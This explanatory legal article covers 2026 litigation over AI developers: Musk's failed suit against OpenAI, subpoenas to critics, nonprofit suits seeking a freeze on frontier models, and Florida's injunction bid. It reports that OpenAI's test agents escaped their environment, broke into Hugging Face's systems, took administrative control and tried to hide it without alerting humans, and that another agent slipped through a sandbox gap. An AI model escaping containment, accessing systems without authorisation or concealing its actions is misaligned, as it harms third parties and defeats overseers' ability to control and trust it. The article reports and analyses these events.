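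Russell testified about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and users whose attachment to chatbots had ended in psychosis, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also said that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses people at many tasks, would have a very big and growing advantage. Musk got closer to the forbidden subject when he explained why he had helped start OpenAI, telling the jurors that AI might cure every disease and make everyone rich, but "could also kill everyone". Some jurors sent in questions about AI safety, but the judge did not let the lawyers respond.

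Protesters gathered outside the courthouse every day, some with the slogan "AI: Either We Stop It or It Stops Us", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Neither side was asking the court to stop AI.

### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory because judges traditionally decide claims like his. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach.

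The first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit for each claim had run out. The jurors answered yes, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality".

A statute of limitations gives a plaintiff a fixed period to sue, often starting when she knew or should have known of the wrong. The cut-off dates for the three counts were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he realized that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose only in late 2022, when he learned of a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. OpenAI replied that he had known of its for-profit plans for years and that it had spent his donations long before he sued. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes of PBS that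 the case needed a trial partly because the two sides disagreed about what Musk had known and when. Musk testified that he had read only the first page of some documents OpenAI sent him.

Anyone who sues over a company's gradual change of direction risks suing too early or too late. The company can call the injury speculative if she sues at the first sign of trouble, or say that she should have noticed it sooner if she waits until the change is obvious.

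Under the remedies Musk sought, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion, according to WNYC, or up to $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Musk's damages expert attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. The judge was holding a hearing on these remedies when the jury finished.

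Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that this might be difficult, DW reported, because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on those. A party also normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and Musk's antitrust claims were still pending. On May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. As of August 2026 the judge had not granted that request and Musk had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The judge had expressed doubts about the antitrust claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, and had appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute.

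The suit did bring information into the open. OpenAI's leaders had to answer questions under oath, and the public learned about their personal investments. Former colleagues also described Altman as manipulative and dishonest, repeating complaints that went back to when the board briefly fired him in 2023.

### The countersuit

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, a month after he lost the injunction motion. It sought damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction against him. It accused him of press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets, according to NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI says Musk has run 'unlawful campaign of harassment' against company* (2025). Musk's lawyer replied that the bid was serious and that OpenAI's board had a duty to consider it.

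The counterclaims mainly allege unfair competition under California law and interference with OpenAI's expected business. Musk and xAI formally denied them on August 10, 2026, and they were still pending that month. OpenAI wants the court to bar "further unlawful and unfair action". That wording is vague for an order that a judge would have to enforce through contempt. If the order covered Musk's public criticism, it would also raise a First Amendment problem, because courts very rarely forbid speech in advance.

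xAI faced a bill in a separate case, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring its employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, as Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, and xAI gave notice of an appeal. Musk can afford such sums. Most people who want to challenge an AI company cannot.

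### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also demanded documents from organizations that had not sued it. At least seven nonprofits said in 2025 that they had received broad subpoenas, according to Particle News. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence or testimony, and in a federal case a party's lawyer can issue one to someone outside the case without asking the judge first.

The recipients included Encode and The Midas Project, two small groups that campaign for stricter rules on AI. In the subpoenas that reporters reviewed, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also asked for The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

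Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was checking whether critics had coordinated with Musk or taken money from competitors. He considered Encode part of the dispute because it had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit. He denied that OpenAI was suing Encode, and said it was standard procedure for a sheriff's deputy to deliver the papers.

Both groups denied that Musk had funded them. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said his group had never spoken with Musk and that OpenAI could simply have asked. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the publicity. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

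OpenAI had some basis for asking about Musk, since it was suing him over an alleged campaign against it. That lawsuit seems a weaker justification for demanding a small group's conversations with lawmakers. Lawyers told Johnston that the demands were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article in The Verge. The court also seemed skeptical of OpenAI's demands, according to the article. It is unclear whether any judge ruled on the subpoenas to Encode and The Midas Project.

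### What anti-SLAPP laws protect

The nonprofits' complaint resembles the one behind anti-SLAPP laws. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a weak claim brought to punish a critic with legal costs. Most states have a law against such suits, but Congress has not passed one.

In California, a defendant can file an early motion to strike a claim against her. She must first show that the claim arises from her speech on a public issue or from petitioning, which includes lobbying and filing lawsuits. The plaintiff must then present enough evidence to show the claim has at least minimal merit, or the judge strikes it. In state court, the exchange of evidence normally stops while the judge considers the motion. A defendant who wins can generally recover her legal fees from the plaintiff.

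Federal courts in California have applied this law to claims under state law, like OpenAI's counterclaims. Musk could argue that his posts are speech and his lawsuits are petitioning. A takeover bid is harder to describe as either. The law also has an exception for some statements a business makes about a competitor's products.

If OpenAI had sued Encode for defamation, Encode could also have used the law. But the law applies to legal claims, and a subpoena to an outsider is only a demand for evidence. For that reason, a California appeals court refused in 2008 to apply it to subpoenas that a rabbi had sought in order to identify anonymous bloggers.

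A nonprofit in that position has to rely on the ordinary federal rules, which let it object in writing or ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. The judge must do so if the burden is undue. The nonprofit can also invoke the First Amendment. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organization, withhold its membership lists from Alabama, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit protected a political campaign's internal messages. A judge can make a party pay for imposing an undue burden, but a recipient that wins has no general right to recover its legal fees. The Verge warned that fighting the subpoenas could cost a nonprofit as much as complying with them.

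## Nonprofits and individuals ask courts to freeze AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued five of the largest AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence, the AI division of Musk's rocket company). They asked for an order forbidding the companies to develop or deploy new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their request was much broader than Musk's lawsuit, which was about how one company organized itself.

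The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Two other plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, want tighter control of AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

The lawsuit would not stop people from using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they are now, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

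Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". In a press release in the Orlando Advocate, the plaintiffs say that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, have already hacked private companies, entered government databases without permission and submitted a false police report. They also allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

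Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### How the Unfair Competition Law borrows other laws

No California statute forbids companies from training a powerful model. The plaintiffs therefore rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

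Because the UCL bans "unlawful" business practices, a business that breaks almost any statute in the course of its work also breaks the UCL. A private plaintiff can often sue under the UCL even when only prosecutors could enforce the original statute. In 1998, for example, the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff use the UCL to sue a grocery chain for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, which is a crime. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under the UCL, but she can get an injunction and recover money that the business took from her. The statute also covers a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so she does not have to wait until the business has acted.

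The plaintiffs seeking a freeze rely mainly on public nuisance law. In California, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The plaintiffs follow this definition closely, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

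Normally a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures her in a way it does not injure the general public. But maintaining a public nuisance is also a misdemeanor in California, so the nonprofits can argue that it is an unlawful practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and that they need only meet the UCL's standing rule. The companies will probably answer that plaintiffs who rely on nuisance law must also accept its limits.

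The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, so a judge weighs the harm against the activity's social value. The plaintiffs' best precedent may be the lead-paint litigation. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they or businesses they had taken over had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The executives' warnings could help prove similar knowledge about AI. However, the paint was already on the walls of children's homes, and the plaintiffs in that case were local governments. When OpenAI faced a nuisance claim in Hawaii, it argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

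A practice can also be unfair without breaking any law. To decide whether it is, some California courts weigh the harm to the public against the business's reasons, while others require the plaintiff to show that the practice offends a policy found in a statute or regulation. Under the second test, opponents of frontier AI can cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Building a model that nobody can control arguably offends the policy behind the act.

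But the companies can reply that the legislators considered catastrophic risk and chose to require disclosure instead of imposing a ban. This may not defeat the lawsuit outright. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that another statute protects a business from a UCL claim only if that statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and a duty to report risks does not clearly permit a company to create them. Still, it is hard to argue that a disclosure law expresses a policy in favor of a freeze.

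### The Hugging Face breach and a narrower lawsuit

Six weeks before the freeze suit, another nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), used the UCL to bring a claim based on California's computer-crime law. It sued OpenAI in the same court on September 29, 2026, over a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using an internal research model without the filters that normally keep its models from high-risk hacking. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but agents had found a way on by May 26. On July 5, OpenAI took offline the software they had compromised, and it resumed the tests two days later. On July 10 and 11, agents used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, obtained confidential information and gained administrative control over parts of its network.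 About 700 agents took part. On August 26, OpenAI and METR, a research nonprofit, published reports on what went wrong. LASST draws on both reports in its complaint, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

METR found that some agents described the conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical" but did not try to alert a human. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

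California Penal Code section 502 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system without permission or cause someone else to do so. The system's owner can also sue for its losses, but Hugging Face has not. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said his group went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was not acting. LASST does not own the computers, so it needs the UCL to bring the claim.

OpenAI might answer that the agents broke in by themselves. LASST expects this defense and relies on Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST wrote in a blog post that AI developers cannot escape responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face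 system breach incident*.

The section stops a defendant from blaming the AI, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the section does not establish what people at the company knew. If OpenAI's staff understood on July 5 that agents had broken out, and restarted the tests anyway, they at least knew that it could happen again, but that is different from knowing about the attack on Hugging Face. The section also may not apply at all, because it covers harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

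LASST is asking the court to bar OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It also wants OpenAI to change development practices that LASST calls unsafe. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

A judge could grant the ban on hacking much more easily than a freeze. The ban concerns something that has already happened, and OpenAI could hardly claim that it would hurt legitimate business. But it might not achieve much, since the law already forbids the same conduct, and judges tend to dislike orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. The word "knowingly" would again be a problem. If another group of agents escaped from a test, OpenAI could say that it had not known, and so had not disobeyed the order. The changes to its development practices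 would probably do more to prevent another break-in, if the judge specified them exactly.

### Standing and diverted staff time

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the UCL. Some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses without a client who had suffered any injury, and voters passed a ballot measure that year to stop them. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair practice.

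The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, and none says that an AI model took its money or damaged its property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the Hugging Face breach. The freeze plaintiffs say they put aside planned projects to deal with the harms that the five companies' models threaten.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy of discouraging doctors from referring patients to providers outside its network. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising its member doctors. Two lower courts thought this was not a loss of money or property. Justice Leondra Kruger disagreed because the association pays its staff, who could not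 spend those hours on other work.

The court required that the organization have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and that it spent the resources in response to a practice that threatened that mission. Time spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing for it, doesn't count.

Those limits could cause problems for groups whose main work is AI. Aetna's policy interrupted the medical association's ordinary business. But LASST exists to deal with unsafe technology, and the Alliance for Secure AI exists to deal with AI, so OpenAI can question whether a briefing on an AI accident diverted either group from other work. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative do have other work, but they will need to show which projects they put aside and which company's conduct was the reason. That may be harder in a suit over five companies' entire development programs than it was for the medical association,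 which was responding to a single Aetna policy.

A federal court would probably find that all of these groups lack standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged federal decisions that had made an abortion drug easier to get. The associations said they had diverted money and time from other work to studies and public education. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that an organization can't "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes.

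That explains why both lawsuits are in San Francisco Superior Court. The companies would also have trouble moving the freeze suit to federal court. Defendants generally cannot remove a case merely because the parties come from different states if any defendant is based in the state where the suit was filed. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California. If the companies found another ground for removal, a federal judge who applied the Supreme Court's rule would have to send the case back to state court.

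### Individuals who sued first

People with fewer resources had already asked courts, mostly federal ones, to stop AI development. In 2023 the Clarkson Law Firm brought a class action against OpenAI over its use of personal data. The firm asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's products and on their development, Courthouse News reported. The freeze would last until OpenAI had set up, among other things, an independent council to approve new uses and a fund to compensate class members. The plaintiffs seem to have dropped the case within months, keeping the right to refile, according to techyes' *A lawsuit alleging privacy violations by OpenAI was dismissed*.

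Clarkson and another firm, Morgan & Morgan, filed a similar suit, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, whose complaint eventually ran to 204 pages. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in a two-page order in May 2024 (Brittain, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*). He accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He said the complaint contained so much irrelevant material that he could hardly assess its legal claims, which included one under the UCL. He did not reject those claims, and he let the plaintiffs try again.

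A Florida woman asked a California court to halt further commercial deployment until OpenAI added safety measures to keep its technology from "surpassing human intelligence and harming others", according to Ettinger's *OpenAI sued for kickstarting the robot apocalypse*. In March 2026 a Vermont man asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its model at all. The judge refused within a day or so, according to Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026).

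Tamlyn Hunt's case in Hawaii produced the most detailed ruling. Hunt, a lawyer who represented himself, had spent two years trying to get state legislators to create an office of AI safety. On May 6, 2025, he sued OpenAI in federal court and asked for a temporary restraining order (TRO) to keep its products out of Hawaii. He explained in the Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. OpenAI could return once it adopted safety measures it had endorsed, such as its abandoned promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research.

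The court did not rule on Hunt's request for a temporary restraining order that spring. He filed an amended complaint two weeks later, which made the request moot, and he did not make another request. OpenAI moved to dismiss the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), and Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed it on September 17.

Otake ruled that Hunt lacked standing. She italicized the verbs in his claims that professional jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misappropriate Hawaiian culture. She found that none of these harms was certainly impending, and that Hunt had not shown they would affect him differently from other residents. Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a particular stake. That might have helped him in a Hawaii state court, but Otake held that it was not enough in federal court. She also permanently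 dismissed one claim based on the state's duty to protect natural resources as a public trust, because that duty binds governments, not private companies.

OpenAI had also argued, more ambitiously, that the case raised a "political question". Federal judges refuse to decide a question if the Constitution leaves it to Congress or the president, or if there is no legal standard for answering it. OpenAI said that Hunt's complaints were policy issues, which a judge could settle only by balancing competing interests across society. Hunt replied in his article that he was not comfortable leaving the matter to this president or this Congress, because they had done nothing to regulate AI.

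Otake left the point undecided. Hunt's reply is weak, because a judge does not gain power when Congress fails to act. But OpenAI's argument is doubtful too. Otake cited a 2007 case in which the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against Caterpillar over bulldozers sold to Israel. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so the court could not have ruled against the company without condemning a decision about foreign aid. In Hunt's case, nobody in the government had decided that OpenAI should offer ChatGPT in Hawaii without his safeguards, and judges regularly decide claims about defective products and nuisances.

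Otake allowed Hunt to amend his complaint, and Hunt asked again for an order against OpenAI. On October 9 the judge told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI answered within a week that Hunt was still alleging potential future harms, and that an order against one company would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

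### Objections to a freeze

The plaintiffs seeking a freeze avoid Hunt's standing problem if the *Aetna* decision covers them, but the five companies can still make most of OpenAI's other arguments.

The plaintiffs have better evidence than Hunt did that the harm is more than speculative. AI agents have now broken into other people's computers, so that danger is no longer hypothetical. The executives' warnings are also easier to use than the extinction estimates that the judge kept out of Musk's trial, because a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it.

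The statements are weaker evidence than the plaintiffs would like. Altman said in June 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Hunt conceded that Altman was probably joking. Amodei's 1 in 4 estimate covers the whole future of AI, so a judge cannot tell from it how likely a disaster is before trial, or how much of the danger comes from the next model.

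The break-ins are good evidence for an order against break-ins. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs also have to argue that companies cannot reliably control today's models, that more capable models will fail in the same way with far worse results, and that companies are making this more likely by handing AI research over to AI. A judge could find that past incidents prove the first point. The other two are predictions, and experts disagree about them. The plaintiffs answer that the court should not wait for proof, because it would come only as a disaster with mass casualties.

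California's looser test for a preliminary injunction, which considers the size of the harm, gives that answer some weight. But the same court has shown that it is much easier to act on a specific danger. In April 2026 a woman said that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. Within about a week after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order affected one account and cost OpenAI almost nothing, whereas a freeze would cost five companies billions of dollars. Because the plaintiffs are private, they would have to post an undertaking against those losses.

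**Regulation by judges.** The political question doctrine is federal, but California courts also worry about judges doing the work of other branches of government. The state's appeals courts have said that judges may decline to hear a UCL case that would require them to do an agency's job or set complex economic policy. In 2007, for instance, one refused to let a nursing-home resident use the UCL to enforce minimum staffing levels, because it thought the state health department was better equipped to do so. The companies can also point out that California's politicians have considered stricter rules and rejected them. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models.

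Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, says the plaintiffs are only asking the court to apply existing law. They also have a good answer to the nursing-home case, since no agency licenses frontier models and a judge would not be interfering with anyone's work. In the complaint, they argue that no other industry has a right to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous.

The order would be hard to administer once granted. According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, the plaintiffs want the suspension to last until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. Someone would have to decide what counts as proof, examine each new safety method and rule on each request to resume. The UCL lets a judge appoint a receiver to help with such work, but the court would still, in effect, be running a licensing system for five companies.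 The companies may also raise a free-speech objection.

The terms of the proposed freeze are vague. People have described it as covering "new" models, "the most advanced" models, or models that "can escape human control", and each wording would result in a different order. A freeze on "new" models would forbid even a small, cheap model that is less capable than one already on sale. Under a freeze on models that "can escape human control", a company could claim that its next model cannot escape and continue developing it.

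A judge could instead forbid each company to develop anything more capable than its best current model. That order would be clearer, but a new model may be better at writing software and worse at chemistry, so the judge would have to choose a test of capability. She would also have to decide whether "best current model" means the best one on sale or the best one in the laboratory, and whether a company may keep improving a model after release. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, though companies can often make a model more capable without using more computing power.

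Phil Aroneanu, who founded the Irreplaceable Education Fund, told UA.News that a freeze must define which work has to stop, how anyone will verify compliance and what happens to violators. He thinks this requires government inspectors with the power to halt the work, though a legislature would have to create that inspectorate. He also thinks limiting public releases would not be enough. He is probably right, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model OpenAI had not released.

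Otake doubted that removing OpenAI from Hawaii would help when similar companies could stay. The plaintiffs seeking a freeze have partly answered this objection by suing five developers at once. A joint order might even suit the defendants, because no company would have to stop alone. CBS News reported that in October 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all voiced support for an industrywide slowdown. OpenAI had already said it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, but it could end that pause at any time.

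Developers that the plaintiffs did not sue could carry on, including those in China, which a San Francisco judge has no practical way to stop. A state court does not have to apply the federal rule that an order must be likely to cure the injury, but a judge weighing the harms on each side will still want to know what a freeze would achieve if Chinese companies used the time to catch up. The Irreplaceable Education Fund argues that a pause would not weaken the United States if Washington negotiated an agreement with Beijing. Neither the nonprofits nor the five companies can bring about such an agreement, and the judge cannot order one. The fund has also called on the new Congress to freeze new AI development, and says the courts need to act in the meantime.

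## Florida and eight other states ask courts to restrict OpenAI's model development

Florida asked a judge to restrict OpenAI before the nonprofits sued for a freeze in November 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier wants to stop the company from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. A state has several legal advantages over a nonprofit, but Uthmeier is suing in Florida, and OpenAI develops its models elsewhere.

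### The complaint and the fight over which court

Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County. Prosecutors had read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, all under Florida law, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it could encourage suicide and violence and make teenagers dependent on it.

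He asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and for permanent injunctions that would mainly affect how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT, what it warns users about and how it handles children's data. He also mentioned human extinction as a danger the defendants had acknowledged.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A state is not legally a citizen of any state, so OpenAI could not base federal jurisdiction on the parties being from different states. It had to show that the case involved federal law. It pointed to a count based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal statute that requires parental consent before online services collect data from children under 13. Uthmeier had argued that breaking COPPA is also an unfair practice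 under Florida law. OpenAI replied that this was in substance a federal claim, and that state attorneys general can enforce COPPA only in federal court.

Uthmeier had expected OpenAI to try to move the case to federal court. In the complaint he disclaimed any federal claim and wrote that he cited federal statutes only to show what counts as unfair. He called the move "preposterous" and said OpenAI wanted delay. OpenAI itself cited three similar state suits, against Meta, TikTok and Discord, that federal judges had sent back to state court. It did so to argue that its attempt was reasonable enough that it should not have to pay Florida's legal fees.

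Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. She held that a state consumer claim does not become federal just because it relies on a violation of federal law, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). She also rejected complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal statute covers a subject so fully that courts treat any state claim about it as federal. Her decision settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that COPPA overrides the count on children's data.

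The dispute took about ten weeks, during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The motion for a temporary injunction

On September 28, Uthmeier filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction. He asked the judge to forbid OpenAI to do six things while the case continues:

- develop any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval
- offer ChatGPT to minors in Florida
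- collect data from Florida children under 13 without notice, parental consent and security procedures
- misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or fail to warn about its faults
- claim that ChatGPT has human attributes it does not have
- let ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

Most of these requests follow from the June complaint, but the one about model development has a weaker connection to it. A temporary injunction is meant to protect what the plaintiff might win at trial, so it normally has to relate to the claims in the complaint. OpenAI can argue that a lawsuit over a chatbot's effects on its users cannot support an order about training new models. Uthmeier could answer that he accused the company of inadequate safety testing and of dissolving its safety teams, which are failures of development. He could also amend the complaint to add the break-ins.

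As of mid-November, the judge had not ruled on the motion.

### Why an attorney general has an easier path

Uthmeier does not have the standing problem that defeated Tamlyn Hunt's case in Hawaii. The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act authorizes him to seek an injunction against anyone who has violated, is violating or is likely to violate the act, once he determines that a suit would serve the public interest. A private person can seek an injunction under the act only if the violation has harmed them.

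He also does not need to post a bond under that act. Florida's nuisance statute, his other main basis for an injunction, lets the judge waive the bond.

Florida's remaining advantage is a lighter burden of proof. Uthmeier argues that he only has to show that he is likely to win, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Florida's appeals courts have generally agreed that judges should presume irreparable harm when the government enforces a statute that provides for injunctions, because legislators have already decided that violations hurt the public. The *Florigrown* decision required proof of all four elements, but it does not contradict this presumption because the plaintiff was a private company.

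The presumption helps Uthmeier much more with advertising than with model development. Florida's legislators have decided that deceptive advertising harms the public, but have made no such decision about training a model without outside approval. The act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or distributing goods and services. A training run is hard to fit into that definition before anyone has offered the model to a customer. Uthmeier would have to persuade the judge that unsupervised development is itself an unfair practice or a public nuisance before he could rely on the presumption.

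### OpenAI's own warnings

Much of the motion consists of statements by people at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined its board, said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "broader interventions". Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control.

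Uthmeier concluded that the defendants had endorsed his request. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he wrote (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

The hearsay rule should not keep these statements out, because they are OpenAI's own. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote when he left Anthropic in September that both companies were "gambling with our lives". OpenAI did not make that statement, so Uthmeier may need Coxon to testify.

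The warnings are good evidence that OpenAI knew its research was dangerous, which supports Uthmeier's claims of negligence and nuisance. But they make his claim of deception harder to support, because OpenAI told the Security Council about the danger. Uthmeier can reply that a parent who reads that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default" has probably not heard Altman's speech. That is a fair point about advertisements for a chatbot, but those advertisements concerned what ChatGPT tells a fifteen-year-old, while the warnings were about future models that people might lose control of.

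OpenAI did not endorse this order. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A chief executive can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still oppose an order that stops only his own company. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the motion, and the judge could have entered an order by consent if OpenAI had agreed, but a speech in New York does not count as consent in a Florida court.

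Using warnings this way could also lead OpenAI to disclose less, since its lawyers won't want every report to become an exhibit. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's runaway agents comes from the company itself, which published six reports of misbehavior by its models that September. A judge probably can't exclude the statements to encourage disclosure, but legislators could protect some safety reports from use in lawsuits.

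### Whether a voluntary pause defeats the request

On September 25, three days before Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI announced that it was keeping its most capable models paused. An agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. The pause, the company's second in less than three months, covered training, evaluation and any use of those models with tools. Pusateri said OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place."

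Defendants often stop the disputed conduct once they are sued and then argue that the judge has nothing left to decide. Because they could start again once the case ended, federal courts apply the doctrine of voluntary cessation, under which the case continues unless the defendant shows that it is very unlikely to resume the conduct. The federal doctrine does not bind Florida's courts, though they tend to reason similarly. The consumer act also covers a company that "has violated" it, as well as one that is still doing so.

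OpenAI could not pass that test, because it has said it intends to resume training and it already did so after its earlier pause.

A court can let a case continue and still refuse an injunction. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the federal government sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he then resigned from those boards. The Supreme Court ruled that his resignations did not end the case, but it upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction because the government had not shown a real danger that he would break the law again.

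Uthmeier therefore has to show that OpenAI is likely to resume unlawful training, not merely that it will resume training. OpenAI would say that training with better safeguards is lawful. The two sides would then be arguing about who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, since OpenAI wants to decide for itself and Uthmeier wants an outsider to do it.

OpenAI's pause makes an injunction easier to justify, because an order would burden the company less while its best models are idle. But the pause also makes an injunction less urgent, and a judge may prefer to wait until OpenAI announces that it is about to restart. The pause did not cover OpenAI's less capable models, while Uthmeier's order would apply to every model, so the company would still lose something immediately.

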